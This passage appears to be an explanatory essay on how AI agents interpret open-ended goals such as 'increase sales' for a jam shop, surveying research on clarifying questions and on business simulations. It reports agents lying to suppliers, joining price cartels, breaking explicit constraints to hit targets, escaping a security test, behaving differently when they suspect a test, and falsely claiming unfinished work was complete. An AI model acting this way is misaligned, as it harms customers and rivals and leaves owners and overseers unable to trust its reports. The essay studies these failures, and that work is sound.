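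Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function doesn't mention it. A robot that follows the function literally might walk across lava. Their robot infers that the designer would have written the same function whether lava was harmless or disastrous, since there was none in the situations the designer had in mind. It therefore remains uncertain about lava and, because it plans cautiously, goes around it.

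By the same reasoning, an AI agent can infer very little from the owner's request about whether to telephone 10,000 strangers. No human assistant could have made that many calls, so she would have said "increase sales" whether or not she minded them. Similarly, her request is decent evidence about selling 1,050 or 1,200 jars, because she could picture those amounts, but almost no evidence about selling a million.

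Later researchers gave agents more to learn from than a written reward. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues had agents infer people's preferences from the surroundings. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, people have presumably been taking care to walk around it, so a robot should too. An agent in the jam shop could likewise learn something from the fact that the shop has never opened on a Sunday. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had an assistant infer people's goals from their actions. The assistant helps someone build a structure in the game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person wants. It revises its guesses as the person builds, and people needed fewer actions to finish with its help.

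### Aiming high or low

The most likely level isn't always the best one to aim for. Suppose each percentage point above the owner's level does *a* units of harm and each point below it does *b* units. Aiming one point higher helps if her level is higher than the current aim, and hurts if it isn't. On average, the assistant does the least harm by choosing the lowest level at which the probability that she wants that much or less is at least

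b / (a + b)

If overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting, the assistant should aim at the 25th percentile of what the owner might want. In the original example, that is 5 percent more, because there is a 59 percent chance that the owner wants only that much. If undershooting is three times as bad as overshooting, the assistant should aim at the 75th percentile, which is 20 percent more.

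| The assistant aims for | Average harm if overshooting is three times as bad | Average harm if undershooting is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | 7.7 | 23.2 |
| +20% | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| +100% | 261.8 | 87.3 |

The assistant has the same beliefs about the owner in both columns. The first column is more realistic if the kitchen has to cook the jam in advance and unsold jars go stale, while the second is more realistic if the owner will lose her lease unless she makes the rent.

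Better evidence can outweigh the greater harm of overshooting. Once the assistant has seen the rent letter, there is only about a 20 percent chance that a 5 percent rise is enough. The 25th percentile of the required rise increases to 20 percent, so the assistant should aim for 1,200 jars even if overshooting is three times as bad as falling short.

"Overshooting" must mean something that loses the owner money, time or goodwill. The hotel's full-price order, for example, wouldn't count. As *a* gets closer to zero, the assistant's target under the rule rises toward the highest level it considers possible. An assistant that leaves the owner's evenings and the cook's weekends out of *a* will therefore aim too high.

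An assistant can also avoid committing to one level. It can pause at 1,050 jars, see how the owner reacts, and then carry on. She would lose at most a few weeks of extra sales by waiting, whereas the assistant couldn't undo cooking a thousand jars too many.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

The assistant could ask how much she wants. A question is useful if the answer might change what the assistant does and the change is worth more than the interruption.

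Each percentage point of sales is ten jars, or $30 a month in profit. If overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting, the assistant's best guess of +5 percent still does harm equivalent to losing 7.7 points of sales on average, or about $232 in the first month. If a question takes $5 worth of the owner's time and she knows the answer, the assistant should certainly ask. Even if the chance that she has a level in mind is only one in four, asking is worth about $58 on average.

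By contrast, asking the owner to choose between a red poster and a blue one would be a waste. Suppose one of them would sell two more jars, but the assistant has no idea which. Guessing loses $3 on average, while asking costs $5. If the assistant asks about every poster, the owner will also learn to stop reading its questions, including the one about how many jars to order.

The assistant should ask how many jars the owner wants when the answer would affect its next step. It will put a sign in the window whether the owner wants 1,050 jars or 1,200, so it can do that first, but it should ask before ordering a thousand empty jars.

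The assistant may do better to ask "What do you need the extra money for?" than "How many jars do you want to sell?" An owner who has never thought about a sales target may say "1,500" because it sounds ambitious, and the assistant will then work towards a number that means nothing to her. The question about money is easier for her to answer and gives the assistant a figure it can update. If she doesn't know that either, the assistant can describe what selling 1,050, 1,200 and 2,000 jars would involve and let her choose.

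Some AI researchers recommend that agents follow a policy they call "do what I mean and check". The agent works out the most plausible meaning of an instruction, says what it plans to do, and consults the person before any step with large or lasting effects. An assistant told to sell more strawberry jam wouldn't persuade marmalade customers to switch, and would show the owner a plan before signing a lease on a second shop. It would check with her even if it was sure she would agree, because each plan rules out others that she might prefer.

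Critics of the policy object that an agent can't know exactly what someone means without knowing all their values, so the policy only hides the hardest part of the problem. An agent would need that knowledge to avoid every mistake. But an agent that checks its plan with the owner can manage with a much rougher understanding, because she will correct it. This works only if she pays attention to the plan and the agent shows it to her at the right moments.

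### Do AI agents ask?

Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi tested a way to choose when to ask a clarifying question in *Clarify When Necessary* (2023). Their method, Intent-Sim, has a language model simulate different things a user might mean and estimates how uncertain the user's intention is. The system then asks about the most uncertain requests. When it could ask about only 10 percent of requests, choosing them this way improved its performance twice as much as choosing them at random.

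In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents real software problems with important details removed from the descriptions. In one version, an agent could question a simulated user who had the full description. Agents that asked questions got useful information and solved more of the problems. But the models had trouble telling which descriptions were incomplete, so they couldn't rely on their own judgement about when to ask.

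Zhang, Bradley Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that training may partly explain why models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of single replies, and a confident answer looks more helpful than a question to raters who don't see the rest of the conversation. The researchers instead rated each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. Models trained on these ratings gave better answers to ambiguous questions.

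These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. In early 2026, Anthropic studied how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. That suggests agents have become more willing to ask, but counting questions doesn't measure how often the agent guessed when it should have asked. The coding agents that overstepped incomplete instructions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* also date from 2026.

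In all the tests with missing details, somebody knew the right answer and could supply it. The jam shop case is harder, because the owner may not have decided how much is enough.

### What the developers ask of their models

In its published guidance, Anthropic says it wants Claude to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to interpret their instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before doing something destructive. In the jam shop, this would mean putting up the sign while waiting to hear about the thousand jars.

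OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company treats faithfulness to human intent as the new version's foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

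*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new version of the Model Spec with more guidance on following both the letter and the spirit of a request. The model should consider other evidence of what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to cover the different possibilities and, where necessary, ask or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might regret their request on reflection, or who might want to take a new opportunity, such as a supermarket's offer to stock the jam.

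An AI agent may also use past conversations as evidence, but it shouldn't overgeneralize from them or let them override the details of a new request. For example, it could consider last spring's 8 percent, but if the owner now asks for 1,200 jars, it should aim for 1,200.

OpenAI also warns against going too far beyond the words. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes away the person's chance to decide. For example, a user may later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but it shouldn't act as though the user had already changed their mind. Similarly, an assistant that suspects the owner would be happier with 1,050 jars and more free evenings should say so rather than quietly stop at 1,050.

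The two concerns conflict when instructions are incomplete. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described agents that fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. The October version of the Model Spec lets users override the principle on side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz regrets this change and complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. "Increase sales" is a hard case because a rule to follow the spirit of the request doesn't determine whether to aim for 1,050 jars or 1,200.

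Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and Constantin reports that OpenAI told the public its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Does following the spirit require mind reading?

In July 2026, AI models taking a security test went far outside their task. In the online dispute that followed, some people thought the models had plainly violated both the letter and the spirit of their instructions, but others weren't so sure. One objector, deliberately arguing the less popular side, pointed out that the written restrictions applied to the result the models had to submit, not to how they obtained it. The objector also argued that if the spirit of an instruction means what the person who gave it really intended, an agent could know it only by reading minds.

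The objector's second point was that we use a lot of background knowledge when we call the spirit of an instruction obvious. People reading about a test afterwards know what its designers wanted to measure. A model taking the test may not, and a security test already asks for things that would normally be forbidden. An AI agent in the jam shop is in a similar position if it has never seen the kitchen.

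Both points are good reasons not to blame an agent for every wrong guess. But people follow instructions all day without reading minds, and they usually judge each other by whether they reasonably tried to work out what the speaker meant. This standard resembles reasonableness in agency law. The objector accepted it and argued that the models might have met it.

Suppose one assistant sees the rent letter, aims for 1,200 jars, and later learns that the owner hoped for 1,500. Another gives away 2,200 jars and explains that nobody mentioned a price. Both misunderstood her, but only the first made a reasonable attempt, using the available clues and making a mistake that is easy to correct. The second could have discovered the problem by imagining the owner watching, because she would have said "that's not what I meant" long before the last jar was gone.

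By this standard, someone unsure of the spirit of an instruction should take more care, especially when a mistake would harm someone else. A test may have unusual rules for its participants, but people outside it haven't agreed to them. Similarly, an assistant who isn't sure how hard the owner wants to sell can risk a little of her advertising budget to find out, but shouldn't try a false closing-down notice on her customers.

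Under this standard, the person giving the instruction also has to share relevant information and answer questions. If the owner says "increase sales" but doesn't tell the assistant about the rent letter or answer questions, she can't fairly complain when the assistant stops at 1,050 jars.

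## How do current AI agents treat open-ended goals?

An agent told to "generate profits" can interpret the instruction in many ways, as the jam shop's assistant could. Researchers have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, both simulated and real. But most of these researchers asked for as much money as possible, so an agent that never stopped trying to make more was following its instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents will do to make money than of how much they would consider enough.

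### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine and handles refund requests. In its published instructions, Andon Labs tells the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance" during the year and warns that it will judge the agent "solely" on the final balance.

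That wording doesn't set an amount that would be enough, so an agent that made $5,000 by June and then shut the machine would have failed. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a stronger instruction, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", and presents it as the whole prompt, although the prompt Andon Labs publishes is much longer. "Whatever it takes" seems to remove limits on the means as well as the amount.

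In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared several models on both money and conduct:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
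| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

The model that made the most money never lied, so an agent can try to make as much money as possible without deceiving anyone. The table can't show whether lying increases earnings, because the models also differ in how well they negotiate and plan.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the fake price. A human buyer for the jam shop could save the owner money on sugar the same way, but she might be horrified to learn how the buyer did it.

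Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also behaved differently in the arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers.

The arena may put pressure on an agent that a shop owner's request doesn't. A web page about the company's tests, *Andon Labs*, quotes the instructions for a test of Claude Mythos Preview: "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". An agent under that rule can't know how much profit is enough until it sees what its rivals have made. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids, but cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would act this way in a live business.

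Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a vending-machine test, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable recalled reading the research paper behind the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were an exam question. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its comments suggest that it was wary, though someone who saw only the orders might conclude that it was content with a modest business.

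### Real shops that lose money

The wording was looser in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told the agent, "Your task is to generate profits", and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Read as literally as "increase sales", that instruction would be satisfied by any profit, even one dollar.

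The agent running the shop made no profit. It let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Both an agent seeking a modest profit and one trying to make as much as possible would have accepted the offer. The shop's results are therefore very weak evidence of which goal the agent was pursuing.

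Anthropic thought that a lack of suitable tools probably caused part of the trouble. For a second phase, it gave the agent a system for tracking customers and orders, better inventory records and web search, and an AI chief executive. These changes should help an agent make money whether or not it has a stopping point.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. In one snapshot of the results, 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes, had made a combined 12 sales and lost $2,742. With so few customers, an agent aiming for only a few more sales would look much the same as one aiming for a million.

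### Hitting the number by breaking the rules

The vending agents had to infer most of the limits on their conduct. Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues tested what agents do when the limits are explicit, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In each of their 40 workplace scenarios, the agent's success depends on a performance indicator that is difficult to meet honestly. One version of each scenario orders the agent to reach the result. The other pressures the agent through the indicator, without directly ordering it to cheat or to hit the number at any cost.

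Agents broke a constraint in 1.3 to 71.4 percent of runs, depending on which of 12 models they used, and nine of the models fell between 30 and 50 percent. When researchers later asked the models to judge the same actions, the models often classified them as unethical. Similarly, models in the loophole study identified that the user wanted several objects but handed over one.

A jam shop version might set a target of selling 1,200 jars and forbid emails to customers who have unsubscribed. An agent that emails them anyway to sell the last ten jars has broken the rule to reach a moderate target. So the violation rates don't show whether agents read goals as unlimited, but they do support the earlier warning that a bounded goal protects customers only if the agent will miss it rather than break a rule.

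An agent that falls behind can be dangerous even without a target. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated businesses and told them to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt. The researchers argue that the pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses, and that some of the available options, such as activities on the dark web, are harmful. An agent in this position may only be trying to break even.

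Newer models do better on at least one test of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its authority to complete a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test only measures whether an agent stays within its authority, so an agent could pass it and still sell far more of a product than anyone wanted.

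### Drifting past a target

In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested whether language models from 2024 could hold a quantity steady, using very simple text descriptions of each situation. In some tasks, the model had to keep one quantity near a setpoint, as an animal does with water. In others, it had to keep two quantities in range, harvest a resource slowly enough that it didn't run out, or balance two goals with diminishing returns.

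The models seemed to understand the task and often did it well at first. After a while, some began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others. They usually didn't recover, although in other trials the same models held steady to the end. The problem was worse when they had several goals to balance.

Suppose an agent at the jam shop has to keep about 300 jars in stock and at least $500 in the bank. It does so for weeks, then begins ordering more jars every day and lets the bank balance run down. The owner stated the setpoint plainly, so a vague instruction can't explain the change.

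Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' errors weren't just confusion, because confusion should produce errors in both directions and these resembled runaway maximization. But the pattern could have other causes. For example, a language model's earlier moves are part of the input for its next one, so it may start repeating or exaggerating them without having any underlying aim to maximize. The tasks were also far simpler than running a shop, and the models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that drift can happen than of how often current agents drift. It does suggest that a short test would miss the problem.

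### Stopping before the work is done

Some agents have the opposite fault. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reports that Opus 4.5 regularly failed to finish large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished them.

In one case, a researcher asked an AI agent to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, and told it to work on its own and be thorough. The agent often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. These were typically the harder parts, where a failure would show and a program couldn't easily check the result. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the agent might answer that it had left the matter for future work or had run out of time, although there was no time limit.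 But when the researcher asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it hadn't.

An agent that stops short and readily admits the work is unfinished isn't satisficing, because it hasn't reached an aspiration level. If it also had no good reason to give up, it meets none of Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal.

Suppose the jam shop's owner asks an agent to write to all 40 cafés in the county. It writes to 15 and reports that the campaign is complete. Perhaps those 15 order 200 jars, which covers the rent. The owner has enough sales, but only by luck, and she now believes that the other 25 cafés turned her down. If the agent had written "I stopped at 15 because you have orders for the 200 jars you need. Should I go on?", she could have overruled it, and the agent would have done the same amount of work. The owner sets the aspiration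 level, so an agent can't make an outcome satisfactory by deciding to stop.

Redwood Research suspects that training causes this behavior. If human or automated graders can't easily check an agent's work during training, the agent may score better by skipping a hard part than by visibly getting it wrong, and so learn to look successful. This could also explain why similar agents sometimes do too much, such as using a password they shouldn't in order to complete a task. Both faults make the work look better to someone who doesn't check closely.

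The account comes mostly from one person's use of a single company's models on long, unusually hard tasks with little supervision. Opus 4.6 was already better than Opus 4.5. The researcher gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as demanding for the new models as these were for the old ones, and was especially confident that agents would stop giving up for no reason. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that the group expects of an employee, but an agent can miss that standard without giving up early if its work is poor.

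### Measuring the gap between words and wishes

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan have proposed a "Genie coefficient" that would cover many of these failures. It would measure the distance between what a user asked for and what the AI system did, though their essay doesn't give a formula. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The essay first appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and Schneier on Security reposted it on July 24, 2026.

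Schneier and Raghavan call the first kind of failure a Dionysus genie, after the god who granted King Midas's wish to turn everything he touched into gold. It satisfies the words of a request but not the intent, like the agent that buys a coffee plantation. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. The second kind is the golem, which does the right task but harms others in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, a golem might pose as millions of buyers in the online queue and crowd out everyone else.

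An agent told to "increase sales" is a Dionysus genie if it gives away 2,200 jars, and a golem if it reaches 1,200 by announcing a false closing-down sale. An agent can fail in both ways at once, and the essay recommends scoring the two failures separately as well as together.

*AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), a follow-up essay, describes real incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to book a gym class that was already full, and the agent found out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user wanted one place and got one, so the agent didn't misjudge the amount. The essay's closest example to "increase sales" is a hypothetical agent that has to "reduce a company's costs" and cancels an essential emergency service.

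Whether an agent has failed depends on how a reasonable person would have understood the request, and according to the essay, human judgment has to settle this. The proposal is therefore more relevant to the meaning of goal statements than a bank balance is. If a panel of shop owners agreed that an agent had gone too far at 2,200 jars, we would learn about owners as well as the agent. The panel might disagree, since a founder and a semi-retired jam-maker could reasonably understand "increase sales" differently.

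Schneier and Raghavan suggest testing agents in an isolated copy of a real system, filled with tempting shortcuts. They say some tasks should be impossible to complete honestly. They would run the same model with different amounts of freedom to learn which restrictions work, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also score how well the agent does the job, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing to start or by asking the user endless questions.

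One proposal would test the bounded reading quite directly by giving an agent the same request in several contexts, each with a different reasonable response. "Increase sales" could come with a letter about a $600 rent rise in one test, a supermarket's demand for 3,000 jars in another, and no explanation in a third. An agent that does the same thing in all three is ignoring the owner's circumstances.

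Critics have questioned the need for the measure and its safety. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been discussing and trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. A reader commenting on the original essay doubted that anyone could reliably contain such a test, days after news that OpenAI's models had escaped from one and broken into another company's systems. Another pointed out that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them, or soon will be able to, and Fable's year with the vending machine supports this.

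### An experiment on the wording alone

None of these studies changes only the goal statement. "Maximize profits" and "generate profits" both come from vending machine experiments, but the first tested newer models in a simulation, while the second took place in a real office, so nobody can attribute the difference in results to the verb. No published experiment seems to compare "increase", "increase by 10 percent" and "maximize" while keeping everything else the same.

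Researchers could easily test how agents interpret open-ended goals by simulating a jam shop that sells 1,000 jars a month and telling the agent, in separate runs, to "increase sales", "increase sales by 10 percent" or "maximize sales". The rest of the instructions would stay the same and include no scoring rule or threat of shutdown, because a line like "we will judge you on your final balance" would imply that the agent should maximize, whichever verb was used. The shop should also be able to sell far more than 1,100 jars, perhaps 5,000, at a low cost per jar. Otherwise every agent might stop at about the same level because it had run out of customers.

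The researchers would then record how many jars the agent sold, how long it worked, how much it spent, whom it misled or annoyed, whether it asked the owner anything, and what reason it gave for stopping. If "increase" produced nearly the same results as "maximize", agents would be using the maximizing reading. If they stopped at a moderate level and explained why it was enough, they would be using the bounded reading. Sales that climbed a little each month throughout the simulation would point to the steady-growth reading, and an agent that stopped at 1,001 would be exploiting a loophole.

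Testing whether a goal's wording changes an agent's behavior would take many runs. Suppose an agent lies to somebody in 30 percent of runs when told to "increase" and in 50 percent when told to "maximize". With six runs of each, as in some of Andon Labs' comparisons, the most likely result is lies in about two runs against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each, it is 30 against 50, which would rarely happen by chance. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, so 100 runs for each of the three wordings would cost $31,200, though a shorter simulation would be cheaper.

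Even a clear result would only show how agents behave. They might stop at 1,200 jars because they understand shop owners, or because their training rewards finishing early. So the experiment needs a second half, in which real owners see what each agent did, without knowing which instruction it had, and say whether they would have wanted that from someone they had asked to increase sales. If an agent stopped at 1,200 with cheap and honest sales still available, and most owners said they would have wanted it to continue, that would count against the bounded reading, however sensible the agent's explanation was.
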